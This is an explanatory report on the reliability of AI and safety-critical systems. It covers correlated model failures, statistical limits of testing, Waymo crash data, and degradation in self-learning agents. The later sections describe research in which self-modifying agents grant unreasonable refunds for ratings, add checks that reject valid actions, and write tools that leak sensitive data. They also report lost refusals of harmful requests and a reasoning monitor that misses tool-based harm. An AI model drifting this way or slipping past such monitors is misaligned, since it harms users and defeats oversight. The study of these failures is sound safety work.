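Pan and colleagues recommend enforcing such limits through a separate component that the agent can't disable or alter. Fixed rules in this component block clearly prohibited actions, while a monitor looks for sequences of ordinary steps that together go beyond the task. More severe risks should trigger stronger responses, from extra logging to isolating the whole system. When one agent delegates work to another, the component should check actions against the user's original authorisation. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which longer chains of delegation sometimes led to more unauthorised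 actions, even as the agents completed more tasks.

How strict the limits should be depends on the use. Syed and colleagues propose four tiers, from easily checked work, such as looking up information, to work that can do irreversible harm, as in healthcare. They warn that companies sometimes use safeguards meant for the lowest tier in the highest ones.

These measures limit damage more than they prevent errors. The refund agent could still pay the wrong customer or refuse someone who is owed money. Pan and colleagues consider such controls sound engineering practice, but nobody has yet measured how much they reduce failures in real use.

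### Backups that fail together

Another way to build a dependable system from unreliable parts is redundancy, which means using several parts for the same job. If two systems each fail in 1 per cent of cases, and their failures are independent, both fail in only 0.01 per cent. If the failures are correlated, the two fail together with probability

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the failure rate of each system and *ρ* is the correlation, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for systems that always fail together. With a correlation of 0.3, both fail in 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099, or about 0.31 per cent of cases. The second system then makes failures about 3 times rarer instead of 100 times.

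Two systems provide redundancy if either can do the job alone, as when either of two brakes can stop a car. But when two programs give different answers, users learn only that at least one is wrong. With a third program, they can take a majority vote. If three programs each fail independently in 1 per cent of cases, at least two of them fail in 0.03 per cent. If their failures have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, at least two fail in between 0.31 and 0.92 per cent of cases, depending on how often all three fail at once, so voting may be hardly better than using one program.

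Adding more voters doesn't solve this. A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that *N* voters with correlation *ρ* average out errors only as well as *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, ten voters equal 2.7 independent ones, and a million equal 3.3. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that the error rate of a group of equally correlated models can stay above zero however many models are added.

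### Shared errors among language models

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In the other, which covered 349 models and mostly had more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

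Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so some agreement above random choice is to be expected. These figures also don't show how often two models are wrong at once. But they do suggest a problem with using one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

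Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured joint failures directly in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. In each of 18,000 trials, one agent worked on a retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy, then handed over to a second agent. Ordinary code checked whether each agent had followed the rules. The first agent always used the same small Mistral model.

| Second agent's model | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail if independent |
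|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39% | 37% | 36% | 15% |
| Smaller model, same company | 39% | 51% | 38% | 20% |
| Different company's model | 38% | 37% | 33% | 14% |

When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90 per cent of the trials in which either failed. Using different models significantly weakened the link between their failures, but choosing models from different companies did not reliably weaken it further. The handover may explain part of the overlap, because a bad result from the first agent makes the second one's job harder. However, failures also overlapped strongly in smaller tests where the agents worked separately.

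These models failed in more than a third of trials, so the figures may not apply to better ones. In a further test, the stronger Grok 4.5 was the first agent and failed in only 33 of 1,901 trials, but the second agent also failed in all 33. If their failures had been independent, both agents would have failed together in only about two trials.

Engineers who can't assume that the parts of a system fail independently can still calculate a minimum reliability from measurements of how often the parts succeed together. In one test, four agents using the same model all succeeded in 53 per cent of 717 trials. Bhardwaj and colleagues used data on how often each pair and each group of three succeeded together to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that all four would succeed at least 41 per cent of the time. With data on only single agents and pairs, they could guarantee just 25 per cent.

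Having several models vote does not always beat using the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting did not reliably pick out the correct answer. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting brought less than half the gain expected if the models failed independently, and no group of models beat the best single one.

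However, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which voting among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), models had to list hazard codes for chemicals, and voting corrected 36 of 37 failures by single models. That test used only seven chemicals, and the models might well have failed on different ones by chance.

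The most likely explanation is that voting removes random errors but not errors the runs share. If so, there is a limit to how much running one model several times can reduce errors. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes that runs with different random seeds fail independently, although it also considers what happens if they don't. If independent runs each had a 5 per cent error rate, a majority of five runs would be wrong only 0.12 per cent of the time. But if the model gets 1 per cent of questions wrong every time, no number of runs can bring the error rate below 1 per cent.

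A better backup for a language model is probably a different kind of system, such as a short program that recalculates a refund from the fare rules. The program wouldn't share the model's learned errors, though both would be wrong if the airline had given them an outdated copy of the rules.

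## How much testing and field experience proves

A system with monitors and backups can still fail, so its failure rate has to be measured. Developers often cite a long run without failures as evidence that this rate is low. If the test conditions match those in use and failures are independent, the strength of that evidence depends on the length of the run.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use. The chance that it gets through *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent and take logarithms:

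*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* uses without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

To be confident that its chatbot fails in fewer than one conversation per 1,000, an airline would have to check 3,000 random conversations and find no failures. An agent that passes all 20 test runs might still fail one run in seven.

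The 95 per cent describes the method. If the true failure rate were 3/*n*, the system would get through the test without a failure only one time in 20. The 95 per cent is not the probability that the system is good enough, which also depends on what was known before the test.

If the system does fail during the test, the 3 becomes a larger number:

| Failures in *n* uses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
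| Upper limit on the failure rate | 3.0/*n* | 4.7/*n* | 6.3/*n* | 7.8/*n* | 17/*n* |

### A billion hours and 275 million miles

To show that an aircraft system meets the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, its maker would need three billion flight hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take 1,000 years to log them.

Road deaths are more common, but still too rare for this kind of test. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, uses the US figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

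The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. If the developer wants to measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20 per cent, the cars have to drive much further. Chance makes a count of *x* deaths vary by about √*x*, so the 95 per cent margin is 1.96/√*x* of the count. For a margin of 20 per cent, *x* has to be about 96. The cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to cause that many deaths, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

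It takes fewer miles to show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers if they are much safer. By Kalra and Paddock's method, cars with a death rate 20 per cent below the human one would have to drive about five billion miles to have an even chance of proving it. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to show a lower injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives before release can't establish safety with respect to deaths.

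Two papers had made a similar argument about software in 1993. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no practical amount of testing can confirm the low failure rates that aviation requires. It also rejected two shortcuts. Extrapolating from how quickly debugging reduces failures would take too long as well, and multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs assumes that the programs fail independently, which nobody can confirm at such low rates.

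Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who has seen a system run for ten years without a failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give only about even odds that it will run for another ten without one.

### Using what is known before the test

Assessors usually have evidence besides the test results, such as a mathematical proof, design reviews or experience with similar systems. They can use Bayesian methods to combine this evidence with the test results.

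Suppose an assessor believes, before testing, that a system has no dangerous fault with probability θ. If it does have one, it fails at some unknown rate λ. After *t* hours without a failure, the average failure rate the assessor should expect is

(1 − θ)λe^(−λ*t*) / [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λ*t*)]

A fault with a high λ would probably have shown itself already, and one with a very low λ adds little risk. The worst case is a fault that would typically appear once or twice in *t* hours. This table gives the hours needed to bring the average below one failure per billion hours even in that case:

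| Belief, before testing, that there is no dangerous fault | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 39 million |
| 50% | 280 million |
| 10% | 1.1 billion |

The testing required in the first row is far less than the three billion hours above, and the fleet of 1,000 aircraft would finish it in 13 years. The two amounts of testing aren't strictly comparable, because one is based on a limit on an average and the other on a 95 per cent limit.

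The result then depends heavily on the grounds for the 90 per cent. A 90 per cent probability that a system never fails dangerously may be a modest claim for a short program with a proof of correctness, but nobody could seriously make that claim for a network that recognises pedestrians. For such a network θ is close to zero, and the saving disappears. Littlewood and Strigini had already made the point that an assessor can believe in an extremely low failure rate after a feasible test only by believing in it strongly beforehand. The Bayesian calculation makes that prior belief explicit, so others can dispute it.

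### Waymo's own comparison

The largest body of field evidence on any safety-critical learned system probably comes from Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities. By June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's minimum, but their figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's cars had been involved in at least one fatal crash.

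Waymo compares its number of crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts in the table are calculated from the crash reductions Waymo published.

| Crashes | Waymo | Human estimate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| With a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

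Waymo estimates how often human drivers crash from police records and mileage for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the figure for injury crashes, because about 32 per cent of those in the US go unreported to the police.

Three serious crashes is a small count, but the gap between three and the estimated 58 is too large to be due to chance. If we allow only for chance in Waymo's count, the true reduction is between about 85 and 99 per cent. Any error in the estimate of 58 would add to that uncertainty.

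The benefit varied by type of crash. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions (15 against 404), but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes (88 against 169). The figures include crashes regardless of fault, and a car has little control over the driver behind it.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, published its own study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026. It used the crash reports that self-driving companies had to send to the federal government from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact, whereas human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers read the reports to account for this difference.

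They first removed duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that weren't really crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving, which left 736. For each of these, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, and they answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159. Of those, 64 involved a driverless Waymo. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles in that time.

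| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer | 60 to 75% fewer |
| With non-fatal injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% fewer | 68 to 89% fewer |

The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about what people would report. Driverless Waymos appeared in 372 of the 736 incidents. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83 per cent more than human drivers. The researchers left out 308 of them, and Waymo's advantage would disappear if about 140 of those should have been counted. That seems unlikely, since only 16 per cent of the reports they left out, across all companies, mentioned the police.

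IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. This result means very little, because it is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, where human drivers would have had 1.9. The true rate could be anywhere from 87 per cent below the human rate to almost four times that rate. Waymo has now driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there.

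Teoh and colleagues found a rate of crashes with cyclists 19 per cent above that of human drivers, but this figure was just as uncertain because it came from only three crashes. In Waymo's longer record, its cars injured cyclists in 9 crashes, compared with an estimated 65 for human drivers.

### Why deaths cannot yet be compared

Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reports that three fatal crashes had involved a driverless Waymo by late August 2026, and that the Waymo was not at fault in any of them. All three Waymos were empty.

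- In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles an hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including a Waymo, as described in Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*.
- In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian. Another car then hit the motorcyclist and drove off, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025).
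- In the third crash, a human driver hit a pedestrian, whose body struck the side of a Waymo.

The date of the third crash is unclear, so the count to June 2026 is two or three. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about six in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The IIHS rate is about twice RAND's figure, partly because RAND counts deaths, and a two-car collision that kills one person counts as one death but two involvements.

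| Waymo's fatal crashes | Upper limit per 100 million miles | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 6% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 15% |

The best estimate of Waymo's rate is a third to a half of the human rate, but both upper limits are above 2.2, so the data can't rule out equal rates. Waymo gives the same reason for not publishing a separate comparison of deaths. The human figure is also a rough match because it covers whole urban areas, including faster roads where crashes are more often fatal.

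If only crashes that were Waymo's fault were counted, the total would be zero, and the rule of three would put the upper limit at 1.1 per 100 million miles. Comparing this with 2.2 would be unfair, since many of the human drivers in fatal crashes weren't at fault either.

If Waymo's true rate is half the human one, it needs nearly 900 million miles for an 80% chance of showing a difference. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at just over 220 million miles in March, and it was adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace it will have enough miles in about three years, but by then much of the evidence will come from software it no longer uses.

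### Disputes about the comparison

Zipper (2026) answers the question in his title, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, with "We Don't Know". He is right about deaths. The evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers is much stronger for injury crashes, though how strong depends on several choices.

**The human baseline.** Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare self-driving cars either with how people actually drive, including when drunk or tired, or with how well they could drive. But nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, which the second comparison would require. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 90 per cent fewer than recent human-driven models. The comparison with recent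 models addresses the objection that people drive older cars, but its human baseline still includes drunk drivers.

Drunk drivers affect the human crash rate most for deaths. Kalra and Paddock put alcohol's share of fatal crashes at 41 per cent. If nobody drove drunk and total mileage hardly changed, the human rate of fatal crashes could fall by up to that much. With the full reduction, human drivers would have had about 3.5 fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, and a count of two or three for Waymo would no longer suggest much of an advantage.

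The choice of area makes an even bigger difference in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo's estimate includes unreported crashes and concentrates on the districts where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's estimate matches its routes more closely but relies on more modelling.

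The way to combine the two sets of figures that is least favourable to Waymo is to count every injury crash its cars reported, but only the human drivers' injury crashes that reached the police, across the wider areas. Waymo's rate would still be 55 per cent lower, at 0.67 crashes per million miles against 1.49. The periods and mix of cities differ, but it's hard to see how any reasonable baseline would make the advantage disappear.

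**Unreported crashes.** Waymo's 82 per cent reduction would be about 75 per cent without its correction for unreported injuries. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so its figures for those probably understate its advantage. Police practice also varies by place, and Waymo (2025) warns that police-reported crash rates in California are hard to compare with those elsewhere.

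Nearly half the Waymos in the IIHS crashes (31 of 64) had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags fell as much as crashes that caused injuries.

**Easy conditions.** Waymo's cities have little snow, and the comparisons leave out freeways. In the IIHS data, 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that crashes at lower speeds are usually less severe. A larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark (41 per cent, against 27 per cent for people), which Jacobs finds surprising, but robotaxis may simply do more of their driving at night.

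Comparing the cars with human drivers from the same counties removes some of this bias, since both drive in the same weather. But it doesn't show how the cars will perform in new places. Waymo plans to open in Denver before the end of 2026, and its miles in Phoenix are poor evidence about driving on snow.

**Company data.** The IIHS study judged crashes independently but relied on Waymo for the mileage. Waymo would have had to report three times the miles it drove to produce a false reduction of 68 per cent. Underreported crashes are a more realistic worry, because a rival, Cruise, did not fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Waymo's crash reports are public, though, and an injury crash would be hard to hide from the other people in it. Cruise and the other companies in the study published no usable mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

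In January 2026, a Waymo self-driving car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that the federal road safety regulator had opened an investigation. One such crash barely changes an average over hundreds of millions of miles, but it may reveal a fault that would recur near other schools. A recall also identifies a particular fault that the average hides, but it doesn't invalidate the crash record, which already includes the miles driven with that fault.

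Pauses in service affect the comparison in another way. If a company takes its cars off the road during a flood, they drive no miles in the worst conditions, while the human figures include everyone who drove through the water. The pause is sensible and may save lives, but the record then doesn't show how the cars would cope in a flood.

### Simulation and accelerated tests

Simulation can produce in an afternoon situations that a fleet might encounter once in ten years. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) describes reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, with the company's software in place of a human driver. Waymo says its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

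This is useful evidence about deaths, which the road data can't yet provide. But the test contains only crashes that people had, so it leaves out any new kind the software might cause, for example by stopping where a human wouldn't. It also relies on the simulated cars and pedestrians reacting as real ones would.

Accelerated testing concentrates on dangerous situations and then allows for how rare they are:

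failure rate = sum of (how often each situation occurs × probability of failure in it)

Suppose a car meets a dangerous situation once in 100,000 miles. If it handles 3,000 such situations without a failure, its probability of failure in each is at most one in 1,000, by the rule of three. Its failure rate is then at most one per 100 million miles. Confirming this on ordinary roads would take 300 million miles.

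The saving assumes that the developer knows how often dangerous situations occur, that the tests represent them fairly, and that the list of situations is complete. If the list omits a situation that occurs once in ten million miles, and the car always fails in it, the real failure rate is at least ten times the supposed limit. Running more tests from the same list would not reveal this.

Simulator errors also limit what simulated testing can prove. If the simulator wrongly shows the car avoiding a crash in 1 per cent of dangerous situations, the real car could crash once every ten million miles and still have a perfect simulated record.

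Computing power is a much smaller obstacle. Ten thousand computers, each simulating flight at 100 times normal speed, could simulate three billion hours in about four months. But the result would support a claim of one failure per billion hours only if the simulator left out or misrepresented dangerous events less than once per billion hours, and the evidence for this has to come from real flights.

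Field data can at least test a simulator on common events. Waymo's 183 injury crashes are enough to check whether a simulator predicts roughly the right number and types of injury crashes. But Waymo's three crashes with a serious injury or death are too few to check much about the simulator's predictions for the most severe crashes.

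## Systems that go on learning after release

A fleet of self-driving cars will be running different software by the time it has driven far enough for its fatal crashes to be compared with those of human drivers. The problem is worse for a system that keeps learning in use, because it may change every day, and some of the changes may make it less reliable.

### Four kinds of change

| Kind of change | Everyday example |
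|---|---|
| The maker retrains the system from time to time | A bank retrains its card-fraud program every three months on recent fraud |
| The system updates continuously from new data | A phone keyboard learns the names and slang its owner types |
| The system learns by trial in the real world | A heating controller tries different start times and keeps the ones that save energy |
| An agent rewrites its own memory, tools or instructions | After a complaint, a travel assistant adds "always book an aisle seat" to its notes |

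Retraining, continuous updating and learning by trial and error usually change a network's parameters, but an agent that learns by rewriting its notes can leave its parameters fixed. Periodic retraining is the easiest of these methods to control because the developer can test the new version before anyone uses it.

### Why new learning erases old skills

A neural network uses the same parameters for many tasks, so training on a new task can alter the ones an old task depends on. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, derive how much damage a small update does. If the network had already learned the old tasks as well as it could, one training step raises its loss on them by about

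½*η*² *g*ᵀ*Hg*

where *η* is the size of the step, *g* is the direction that the new task favours, and *H* describes how steeply the old loss rises in each direction. The damage therefore depends on which parameters the update moves as well as on how far it moves them.

An invented network with two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows how learning a new task can needlessly worsen performance on an old one. Both parameters start at 0. The loss on the old task is 10*a*² + 0.1*b*², so moving *a* away from 0 raises it a hundred times as much as moving *b* by the same amount. The loss on the new task is (*a* + *b* − 2)². Ordinary training moves both parameters equally and stops when each is 1. The network has then learned the new task perfectly, but its loss on the old task has risen from 0 to 10.1. Setting *a* to 0 and *b* to 2 would have solved the new task equally well, with an old-task loss of 0.4.

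A method called elastic weight consolidation looks for solutions like that one. It adds a penalty to the new loss:

(*λ*/2) × Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Here *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on parameter θᵢ, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, setting *λ* to 0.1 gives *a* ≈ 0.02 and *b* ≈ 1.96. The old loss is then about 0.39, and the new loss is almost zero. But if the new task required a large *a*, the network would have to do worse on one task or the other. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes another remedy, gradient episodic memory, which stores examples of old tasks and restricts updates that conflict with them.

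A developer's own progress figures may not show forgetting. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) measured forgetting in a coding agent during training. Between steps 350 and 500, the agent's average reward on tasks it no longer practised fell by about ten points, and the share of these tasks that it solved in all four attempts fell from about 87 to 70 per cent. The training statistic could not show this loss because it covered only the tasks still in use.

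Some of that loss came from runs that broke off or ended in an invalid format. On one set of tasks, the number of such runs rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200. Each scored −1, so the increase could account for about four of the ten points. Practising old tasks again would not necessarily fix this problem.

Systems that keep learning don't always lose their earlier skills. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* cites a study in which pretrained robot-control models resisted forgetting when they kept practising old examples, and regained skills that had declined. The paper also warns that a system may look stable only because it has stopped learning.

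### When the system shapes its own data

A system that learns in use often affects the data it learns from. Suppose a hospital program looks for warning signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Without treatment, 60 of every 100 patients with these signs would become seriously ill. If the program raises an alarm and doctors treat all 100, only 10 become seriously ill.

If the hospital retrained the program on these records without accounting for the treatment, the program would estimate the risk for patients with these signs at only 10 per cent. If its alarm threshold were 20 per cent, it would no longer raise an alarm for them, and up to 60 in 100 would become seriously ill. The alarms would return after the next retraining. Every other version would be dangerous, even though each one fitted its training data.

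A lender has a similar problem because it finds out only whether the people it approved repay their loans. If its program wrongly rejects all self-employed applicants, the lender will never collect the data that would correct the mistake. It could approve a few of them at random to get that data, but a hospital can't withhold treatment at random from patients it believes are in danger.

People can also corrupt the feedback on purpose. A spammer with 1,000 email accounts can use them to mark their own messages as "not spam". Developers can limit how much any one user influences an update, but the spammer can open more accounts. Pan and colleagues cite research in which attackers planted false memories in an agent just by sending it queries.

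Honest feedback can mislead a system too. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that remembered its past cases. Its safety on ten test queries was stable at first but collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had granted a customer an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, so it began to associate refunds with high ratings. The rating may have accurately reflected the customer's satisfaction, but it didn't account for the company's other goals.

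### Learning by trial and the limits of an average

In reinforcement learning, a system has to try actions whose results it doesn't yet know. A heating controller that does this may leave a house cold for a morning, but a car or an insulin pump could kill someone.

Researchers often address this by separating reward from cost. The system looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that solves this problem:

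maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ *d*

E is the expected value, or long-run average, and *d* is the highest cost the designer will accept. A common method subtracts *λ* × cost from the reward and raises *λ* whenever the average cost exceeds *d*, so the system may break the limit many times before the penalty is large enough to stop it.

A policy that stays within the limit can still cause a disaster. Suppose a warehouse robot may do no more than $10 of damage a day on average. It could meet that limit by doing $10 of damage to a shelf every day, or by having a 1-in-100,000 chance each day of a $1 million accident and otherwise doing no damage. A company with 1,000 robots of the second kind would have such an accident about once every 100 days.

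More generally, a limit of *d* on the average cost allows an accident of cost *C* with a probability of up to *d*/*C*. A lower limit makes accidents rarer in theory, but the robot also has to estimate its average cost, and it can't do so from experience if accidents are rare enough. A robot with a 1-in-100,000 daily risk of an accident would run for about 270 years, on average, before its first one. Until then, its recorded average cost would be zero.

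Designers can instead limit the probability of any accident, or the average harm in the worst 1 per cent of outcomes. Both express the aim better, but estimating either still requires information about rare accidents. Where a verified fallback exists, it is more dependable to let the system explore only while that fallback can still prevent harm, as with the car's braking monitor.

### Agents that got worse as they changed

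Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, tested whether models improve written instructions by revising them. They started with "skills", short documents in which experts explain how to do a task. Six models were each told to find problems in the skills and improve the text, and each rewrote them 30 times without test results or other feedback. Each model then used its rewritten skills to do the tasks.

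Every model did worse with its own final version of the skill than with the expert's. On SkillsBench, a set of 87 multi-step tasks, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 percentage points after one rewrite and by 14.6 after thirty. On a test of medical calculations, average accuracy fell from 89.7 to 78.7 per cent, below the 81.1 per cent the models achieved with no skill.

To see what the rewriting removed, the researchers also asked each model to write ten skills from a one-sentence topic, without seeing the expert's text. After thirty rewrites, 84.2 per cent of the expert's points that appeared in all ten skills survived, compared with only 23.1 per cent of those that appeared in none. The models had mostly discarded the points they had not produced on their own. Restoring these points recovered most of the lost pass rate on SkillsBench.

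The experiment probably overstates the loss in a well-run system, because a company that tested each rewrite could have rejected the worst ones. But feedback from new tasks doesn't necessarily protect old skills. Yu and colleagues started with a customer-service workflow (a fixed sequence of steps and prompts) designed for simple tasks, then had GPT-5.1 revise it in response to failures on complex tasks.

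| Success after revision | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted revision | 41.8% | 23.9% |
| Revision told to preserve key features of the original | 52.8% | 33.4% |

Unrestricted revision kept adding checks, some of which rejected valid actions. In this experiment, protecting the old skill didn't make the new one worse.

Agents can become less safe as well as less skilled. Shao and colleagues measured how often two coding agents refused harmful requests, such as those for malicious software, before and after the agents changed. The researchers then added a short instruction to reduce the loss of safety.

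| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: strategies from earlier coding tasks | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow: steps revised to improve coding scores | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The revised workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and chose the best. It tended to choose the most detailed answer, which could be the most dangerous one when the request was harmful. In both cases, the added instruction only partly restored the refusals. Shao and colleagues also found that models became less safe after training on self-generated tasks, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

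*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could modify themselves with copies that couldn't. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, an agent first did ordinary tasks and could revise its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then prevented further changes and gave it new tasks that it could complete without breaking any safety rule. The models tested were Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

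The changed agents completed 47.2 per cent of the new tasks, against 35.7 per cent for the unchanged copies. They also failed 316 of the 720 safety tests (43.9 per cent), while the unchanged copies failed none. These safety results exaggerate the difference, because the researchers searched for tests that the changed agents would fail and the unchanged ones would pass. Across all the tests the researchers tried, the changed agents failed 32 per cent and the unchanged ones 24 per cent. Even these figures come from a search for failures, so they don't show how often such agents fail in ordinary use. Kimi K2.5 judged all the results, including its own.

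Changes to tools led to the most safety failures. In one case, the agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. A monitor that read Kimi K2.5's written reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 55 per cent of the harmful outputs that involved tools, because the fault could be in the tool's code while the reasoning looked harmless.

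Memory can also become less useful as it grows. *Hippo* (2026) explains that new entries compete with older ones for space in the model's input, so an agent may store a useful lesson and never see it again. Hippo's method, which replays past experience, outperformed an agent without memory on both early and unfamiliar tasks. But researchers don't yet understand all the causes of decline. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) mainly studied web-browsing agents with one method of learning from memory, and could explain only part of their performance loss.

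### Why evidence lapses

These experiments support the main argument against relying on a system that keeps learning:

1. A test result or a count of failures is evidence about the version that produced it.
2. Learning creates a new version.
3. Without further evidence, nobody knows that the new version fails no more often than the old one.
4. So after each update, the old evidence no longer supports the reliability claim by itself.

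Suppose an airline's chatbot handles 500 conversations a day and updates itself every night. Even if staff check every conversation and find no failures, the rule of three shows only that the day's version fails in fewer than 1 in 167 conversations. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take six days of conversations without a failure, all with the same version, and each version lasts only one day.

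The third premise is the most questionable. Most updates change only part of a system's behaviour, so discarding all the evidence about the previous version would be wasteful. Developers have several ways to apply some of that evidence to the new version.

**Bounded updates.** Limiting how far the parameters move is a weak safeguard, since a small change to an important parameter can do more damage than a large change to a less important one. Limiting how much the answers change is better. If each case has one answer, the new version can be wrong only where the old one was also wrong or where the two differ, so its failure rate is at most the old rate plus the share of cases on which they differ.

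Developers can measure that share without knowing the right answers. If two versions differ on 20 of 100,000 recent cases, the true share is below 29 in 100,000 with 95 per cent confidence. An old limit of 1 failure in 1,000 then becomes about 1.3 in 1,000, with somewhat less confidence because either limit could be wrong. This is useful for a single update, but a hundred such updates would add almost 3 percentage points to the limit unless the developer collected new evidence along the way. The method suits a classifier much better than an agent, which may take different actions each time it runs.

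**Regression tests** rerun old tests on each new version, and they revealed the forgetting in *Arctic-SWE*. They catch only the failures they cover. If an update breaks one conversation in 500, a random set of 500 old conversations has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of the broken ones. The checker can also change. Levy and Berger acknowledge that their automatic checker uses a language model and could degrade in the same way as the agents it checks.

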